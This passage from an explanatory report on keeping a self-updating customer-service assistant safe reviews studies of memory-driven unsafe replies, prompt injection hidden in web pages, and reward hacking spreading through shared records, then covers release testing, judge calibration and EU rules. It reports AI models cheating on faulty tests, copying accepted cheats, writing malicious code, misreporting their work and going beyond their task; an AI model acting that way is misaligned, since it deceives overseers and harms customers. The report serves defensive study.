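In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the 40 cases on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe replies 0–10% of the time without the memory and 90–100% of the time with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe replies in any of the four areas.

They then added a safety reminder to the instructions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies for five of the models. Each percentage is based on about ten cases, so a ten-point difference is a single reply.

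| Model | Service: no memory | Service: biased memory | Service: with reminder | Sales: no memory | Sales: biased memory | Sales: with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

The reminder worked well for some models in sales but hardly at all in service, perhaps because a false sales claim looks like a lie while an unnecessary refund looks generous. In the original study, telling models to treat memories only as references lowered the average from 71.8% to 51.4%.

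The repeat shows that the weakness persisted across a generation of models and that at least one developer had largely avoided it. It isn't independent, though, because the two teams share several members and used the same method. The retailer can run the same test on any model it is considering by writing ten biased memories about its own refunds.

Changing the memory itself may work better than adding a warning. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a mixture of correct and misleading memories over three rounds of questions, with simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. One large Qwen model gave misleading advice 83.1% of the time in the final round. Safety instructions reduced this to 53.7%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 26.9%. On tasks that required a series of actions, however, the same tool lowered the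 rate only from 90.4% to 81.7%. A correction tool seems better at fixing false statements than bad working habits.

### Tools and workflows that carry risks along

Memory can also weaken a model's refusals in areas unrelated to what it has stored. Shao and colleagues had a large coding model write strategies for itself after ordinary programming tasks. When those strategies were included in its input, the model refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Reminding it to treat the strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

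A tool that was harmless when the assistant wrote it can cause harm when the assistant reuses it. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a program to remove a fixed list of identifying details, such as names and telephone numbers, from customer records. It later used the program on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In the 2026 repeat, the figure ranged from 24% to 56%. The retailer could have the same problem with a tool that adds up a customer's past refunds. The tool may be fine for telling customers how much they have got back but unsuitable for deciding whether someone is a fraudster.

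Tools from outside are even riskier. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular public software projects, and the most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of them. When told to check each project's safety before using it, that model refused 69%. Liu and colleagues found that such instructions helped some models far more than others. Gemini-3-Pro's acceptance of malicious projects fell from 95% to 3%, while Kimi-K2's fell only from 88% to 87%. A customer service assistant rarely needs to download software, so the retailer should block downloads.

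Automatic changes to the order of work also caused an unexpected problem. Shao and colleagues used a program to find the workflow that solved the most programming tasks. That workflow wrote three answers and chose among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to choose the most complete answer, and complete malware is more dangerous than a sketch. A support assistant that drafts three replies and sends the most complete one might likewise favour the reply with the most promises.

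Self-written instructions can also make an assistant safer. Liu and colleagues let AI assistants take part in Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, and edit their own core instructions. They then gave one assistant's edited instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid commands in web pages. The attack success rate fell on all four models, from 53% to 33% on the weakest. Much of the popular discussion on the network was about security, so the assistant had added useful warnings to its instructions. Whether such a system gets better or worse depends heavily on what it reads, and in customer service it reads many messages from people who want refunds.

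### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Companies usually run many copies of an assistant at once, and the copies may share one memory. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how bad behaviour spreads through such a memory in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 model sessions. In each session, the model acted as an AI programmer and received a problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. Its instructions forbade cheating and told it to report a problem it couldn't solve.

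Programmers working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a record of one another's submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of the programmers cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything, so nobody had to plant the first cheat.

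Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 programmers who then saw them in the record cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. The record still showed how to pass the test, even when the cheat was marked as rejected.

Programmers were less likely to cheat if a teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule before the record marked the cheat as accepted. Of those warned before then, 20% cheated, compared with 82% of those warned afterward.

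Cheating carried over less through written notes than within a conversation. Programmers who had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for those who hadn't. When a new programmer took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% if the first had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if not. Full records of past cases may therefore be riskier to share than short lessons, although a lesson that recommended the cheat would presumably spread it effectively.

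The tasks all involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Still, a forbidden refund with a high rating in a shared memory is much like an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the retailer, that means storing a refund as a success only after the order record confirms that the policy allowed it. Deleting a forbidden refund from the memory is probably safer than labelling it as a mistake, but Vaid didn't test whether deletion stops the spread.

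### Readable text that takes effect at once

Written lessons are easier to undo than new weights because an employee can search the notes for a faulty lesson and delete it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a company can also remove private or outdated information this way.

But people have to read the lessons, and reviewing 3,000 of them at one minute each would take 50 hours. An assistant may also store what it learns in several places. In Liu and colleagues' Moltbook experiment, the assistants saved information in notes, logs, program code and instruction files, which made changes much harder to track.

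A written lesson is also dangerous because it can affect the next conversation within seconds, without passing any test. Deleting it may not undo the damage. If a faulty refund lesson is active for six hours, the retailer's assistant will use it while handling about 500 conversations. The well-rated refunds among them will remain in memory, and the assistant could learn the same lesson from them again. The software should therefore record which lessons were in the model's input for each conversation, so that staff can remove those cases along with the lesson.

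The retailer can automate some changes and require approval for others, depending on how many customers a change would affect and how easily someone could check it.

| What the assistant would write | When it should take effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the current conversation | At once | An error affects one customer, and the order record can often correct it |
| A past case marked as a success | After a check against the order record | A high rating can hide a forbidden refund |
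| A lesson or instruction for other customers | After tests and human approval, as in Snowflake's demonstration | One bad lesson can change thousands of replies |
| A new tool | After a code review, with a list of permitted uses | A safe tool can become unsafe in a different task |
| Refund limits, permissions or the definition of success | Never; only people should change these | The assistant could make any behaviour count as an improvement |

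## Testing, releasing and withdrawing new versions

Changing a document, an instruction or the model's weights gives the retailer a candidate, which is a version that might replace the current one. A careful release takes seven steps.

1. Write down how the assistant should behave.
2. Build a fixed test set from those rules.
3. Run the candidate on the test set, along with the previous version and an older baseline.
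4. Have people grade a sample of replies without knowing which version wrote them.
5. Release the candidate to a small share of customers.
6. Wait for slow outcomes, such as repeat contact and complaints.
7. Extend the release or withdraw it, and keep the old version ready in either case.

### Turning the policy into tests

The rules must be precise enough for two people to grade the same reply the same way. "Refuse most other late refunds" is too vague, so the retailer needs a list of exceptions, such as recalled products or gifts bought before Christmas. To find the remaining gaps, two experienced human agents can separately grade the same 50 conversations. If they disagree about a refund, the rule probably needs rewriting.

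The most useful test cases lie close to a limit. For example, a lamp that arrived cracked qualifies for a refund on day 29 but not on day 31. For each case, the retailer records the correct decision, the required tool calls and any promises the assistant must not make. The retailer then needs to run each case several times.

A good total score can hide failures in a small group of cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test cases concern damaged gifts sent abroad, and the candidate fails ten that the old version passed. The total falls by only one percentage point, although a fifth of these customers would now get a wrong answer. Each important group therefore needs its own limit on failures. For the worst errors, such as showing one customer another's address, a single failure should block the release.

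Engineers should see the scores but only some of the test cases. If they see every failure, they will tend to fix those particular questions, and the score will rise more than the service improves. The same applies to a program like Decagon's Autopilot, which revises an edit until it passes.

### Ten small losses

Suppose the retailer lets a candidate score up to one point below the previous version, because small differences are often due to chance. If each release loses 0.6 points, ten in a row will pass, and the share of correct answers will fall from 90% to 84%.

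The retailer prevents this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed baseline, the version it approved in January, using the same one-point limit. The first candidate is 0.6 points below the baseline and passes, while the second is 1.2 points below and fails.

Comparing against the baseline also makes it easier to tell a real loss from chance. Suppose that on 1,000 cases, a candidate fails 18 that the previous version passed and passes 12 that it failed. The net loss is six cases, but the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is about √30, or 5.5 cases, so the loss could easily be chance. After ten such releases, a comparison with the January baseline might show 100 new failures and 40 new successes, a net loss of 60 cases, which is five times the standard error of about 12.

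The baseline should move up when the assistant improves. Otherwise, an assistant that rose from 90% to 93% by June could fall to 89.1% and still pass. When the refund policy changes, the retailer revises the agreed answers and reruns the baseline with the new policy in its input.

### How far to trust a model judge

People can't grade every run of 1,000 cases, so most companies use a model judge for replies that simple software can't check. Its raw score is usually wrong in a predictable direction. If θ is the true share of correct replies, *q*₁ the share of correct replies the judge passes and *q*₀ the share of wrong replies it fails, the judge reports

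*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Suppose the judge passes 95% of correct replies and fails 70% of wrong ones. An assistant that is right 90% of the time scores 88.5%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 82%. The judge has shrunk a ten-point difference to 6.5 points. If people have graded enough of the same replies to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, the retailer can recover the true figure with

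θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

The denominator, called Youden's *J*, measures how well the judge separates right replies from wrong ones. Here it is 0.65. A judge that passed every reply would agree with reviewers on 90% of the retailer's replies, but its *J* would be zero.

This correction can mislead if the new version makes different kinds of mistakes. For example, training may have made its errors more convincing, so the judge now passes half of them.

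| | Old version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are correct | 90% | 87% |
| Wrong replies the judge passes | 30% | 50% |
| Raw score from the judge | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Score corrected with the old version's error rates | 90% | 91% |

The assistant has got three points worse, but the corrected score says it has improved by one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same reversal with real models. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered exam questions with known answers, and judges marked each reply right or wrong. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

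| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's replies and 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw scores ranked the two models in the wrong order, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake larger. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful. A second judge produced a similar pattern. Stronger judges are available and would probably distort the comparison less, but a company can't know that without checking its judge on its own assistant's replies.

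PPI++, the method that did best, starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust for an unlucky sample:

estimate = *h* + λ(*j*_all − *j*_graded).

Here *h* is the share of human-graded replies that people marked as correct, *j*_graded is the share of all the human-graded replies that the judge passed, and *j*_all is the share it passed in a much larger set. Suppose people mark 87% of 400 replies from the candidate as correct, and the judge passes 88% of those 400 and 89% of another 10,000. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 87.5%. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human grades.

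A mediocre judge therefore saves little human work. With the judge in the example, which passes half of the candidate's errors, 400 human grades and 10,000 judge verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 520 human grades alone. If the judge correctly graded 95% of correct replies and 95% of wrong ones, the estimate would be as precise as one from roughly 950 human grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that combining human grades with an accurate judge can give a more precise estimate than human grades alone.

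Fiedler recommends reporting *q*₁, *q*₀ and *J* for each model, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models. Comparing *J* can miss errors, though. In mathematics, the judge's *J* didn't differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction produced a false lead for Qwen.

A judge can also be well calibrated on average but wrong about one group. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes calibrating by group, but warns that this may not work for groups missing from the human-graded data. If the retailer's reviewers grade no cases involving damaged gifts, the retailer won't know how well the judge grades those cases.

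### What people should read

Reviewers can calibrate the judge and inspect the candidate by grading the same set of replies. The retailer collects both versions' replies to 400 messages, removes the version numbers and shuffles the replies. Reviewers grade each reply against the written policy before they see the judge's verdict. Grading all 800 replies takes 40 hours at three minutes each.

The 400 messages should be a random sample, because the calculations above assume one. A separate set of perhaps 100 can come from messages that the two versions decided differently. That set shows what the update changed, but it can't be used to measure overall accuracy. Reviewers should also have room for comments that fit no category. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, testers noticed that something was off, though no test measured it.

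### What a live test can detect

The candidate next serves a small share of customers. The software should randomly assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version. Someone who writes again then gets the same version, and the retailer can tell which version caused the repeat contact.

A small release quickly catches large failures, but it is bad at finding small ones. The number of graded conversations needed for each version is approximately

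*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers for the two versions. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. With 5% of the retailer's 60,000 unassisted conversations, the candidate gets 3,000 a month, or 100 a day.

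| Fall in correct answers | Graded conversations per version | Time at 3,000 a month | Grading time for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 2 days | 20 hours |
| 90% to 87% | 1,800 | 18 days | 180 hours |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 | Nearly 5 months | 1,470 hours |

So if a two-week test finds no significant difference, the candidate may still be two points worse than the old version.

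Outcomes that software can count take less work to measure. Detecting a rise in repeat contact from 10% to 11% takes the same 14,700 conversations, but nobody has to read them. If the retailer gives each version half of the traffic, it will have enough conversations in about 15 days. An even split exposes ten times as many customers to a possible mistake, so it makes sense only after the candidate has passed the earlier tests and a small release.

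A two-week test also needs another two weeks before the retailer can read the full result, because some complaints take that long to arrive.

### Loops that retrain every day

If an assistant changes daily, each version is replaced before its live test can finish. With 100 conversations a day, the retailer could reliably detect a fall from 90% to about 75%, but not a much smaller one. Even with 1,000 a day, it could detect only falls of about four points or more. Cursor can run five-hour cycles because its users produce far more feedback, but even Cursor found its model's exploits by monitoring what the model did.

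There are two reasonable ways round this. One is to train daily but release only once or twice a month, so that each released version gets a proper test. The other is to keep 5% of customers on a frozen version for several months and compare it with the whole series of daily versions. After one month, with 3,000 graded conversations on each side, the retailer could detect a difference of a little over two points. The comparison would reveal accumulated drift that no daily test could find, but it wouldn't show which day's update did the damage.

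The frozen version must still receive current documents and policies, or the comparison will mix the effects of drift with those of outdated information. Customers assigned to the frozen version miss improvements for a while, so the retailer should rotate which customers get it.

Daily releases then depend heavily on the fixed test set. A new version should go live automatically only if it stays within the limits when compared with both the previous version and the baseline. Unusually good results should also be reviewed, as Meta's 65% ceiling on its reward model's win rate suggests.

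### Signs of drift and when to raise an alarm

After release, the retailer watches a few figures that would move if the assistant left its intended behaviour. The normal values below are invented.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Normal week | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds outside the policy | Order records for about 500 late refund requests | 3% | Above 5.3% |
| Handovers to human agents | Share of conversations the assistant starts | 20% | Below 19% or above 21% |
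| Reply length | Average number of words | 80 | Below 72 or above 88 |
| Agreement with false claims | 400 fixed test conversations in which the customer is wrong | 5% | Above 8.3% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | All channels, same problem | 10% | Above 10.8% |

Alarms for handovers and reply length should go off when either measure rises or falls too far. Fewer handovers may mean that answers have improved or that customers can no longer reach a person. Longer replies may be more complete or may only sound more convincing. The test for false claims should run alongside one with true claims, to catch an assistant that rejects claims whether or not they are true.

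For percentages, the limits come from

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the normal share and *n* is the number of conversations in a week. With a normal rate of 3% and 500 late requests, three standard errors come to 2.3 points. Limits at two standard errors would catch problems sooner, but with five indicators checked weekly they would produce about twelve false alarms a year if each alarm worked in both directions. At three, there would be fewer than one. Real figures vary more than this because of holidays, sales and courier strikes, so the retailer should widen the limits if past weeks often crossed them. The limits for reply length have to come from past weeks anyway.

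A running total catches slow changes that can stay below the weekly limit for months. Each week the retailer takes the rate of refunds outside the policy, subtracts the normal 3% and an allowance of 0.4 points for chance, and adds the result to the total, which never goes below zero. If the rate settles at 4.5%, the total grows by 1.1 points a week and passes an alarm level of 3 points in the third week, though the rate might never cross the weekly limit of 5.3%.

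An alarm is a reason to investigate, because a faulty batch of lamps can raise repeat contact as easily as a faulty update can. The retailer reruns the fixed test set on the current version and the baseline to see whether the assistant has changed. If the alarm concerns refunds outside the policy, the retailer should suspend automatic late refunds while it checks.

### Who approves a release

Whoever decides whether to release an update should have no personal stake in the metric it was meant to improve. If the head of automation earns a bonus for containment, someone else has to be able to block a candidate version that raises it.

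| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing a version or reducing its share of customers | Anyone on duty, without asking |
| Refreshing a page from an approved source | Nobody, but the software logs the change and runs the tests |
| Instructions, shared lessons, search and ranking | The person responsible for that policy, after the tests |
| New weights, new tools or a supplier's new model | The policy's owner and a reviewer from outside the development team |
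| Intended behaviour, agreed test answers, refund limits and alarm levels | Senior management, separately from any release |

The last row needs a separate decision because otherwise a team under pressure can make a failing candidate pass by changing the test. The policy's owner should also write down the limits before seeing the results.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

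The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. A company that measured only completed tasks might well have released it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations but doesn't identify them, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. For the retailer, the equivalent would be an assistant that resolves more requests but sometimes says it has issued a refund when it hasn't.

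### Going back to the old version

To be able to restore an old version of the assistant, the retailer has to store its model, instructions, search index, tool descriptions and handover rules together. If it restores the old model but keeps instructions written for the new one, it will be running a combination that nobody has tested. Facts and policies should stay current, however, because restoring an old refund deadline would create a new error.

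Staff should practise withdrawing a version, including at a weekend, before they need to do it. A company that rents its assistant should ask how long the supplier keeps old models available. If the supplier doesn't keep them, the only fallback may be to send the affected requests to human agents, and the company needs to know how many those agents could handle.

Withdrawing a faulty version doesn't correct the errors it has already made. If the version served 5% of customers for ten days, it handled about 1,000 conversations. If the log includes version numbers, the retailer can find the customers whose damage claims that version wrongly refused and pay them. The retailer should also remove the version's conversations from the training data and shared memory until someone has checked them.

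### European rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will feed back into the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any such loops. The same article requires consistent performance throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data.

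Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular test. Sensible evidence of compliance would include labelling the assistant's own drafts in the training data, comparing each release with a fixed baseline and keeping a frozen version.

An assistant that answers questions about lamps is probably not high-risk, because that category depends mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples close to customer service.

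| Intended use | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Inferring callers' emotions from their voices, for example to decide when to hand over | Yes |
| Monitoring or evaluating the performance of staff | Yes |
| Assessing whether a person can repay a loan | Yes |
| Helping an applicant understand a credit form | No |
| Handling complaints about a loan decision without reassessing the person's credit | No |
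| Warning a worker, and nobody else, about a possible mistake | No |

The emotion category covers only systems that use biometric data such as voice, so inferring frustration from the text of a chat seems to fall outside it.

A support team could most easily overlook the entry on staff. To improve the assistant, the retailer records which drafts its human agents accept, edit and reject. If it used an AI system to turn those records into performance scores, that system would be high-risk under the draft, even if the scores never affected pay. Keeping the feedback out of staff appraisals avoids this and makes the feedback more honest.

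These duties don't apply yet. An amendment signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include all the high-risk examples above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release. According to a passage of the Act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning.

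The rules apply to most systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. A company that relies on this exemption while updating its assistant every week should get advice on what counts as a significant change and keep a record of every release.
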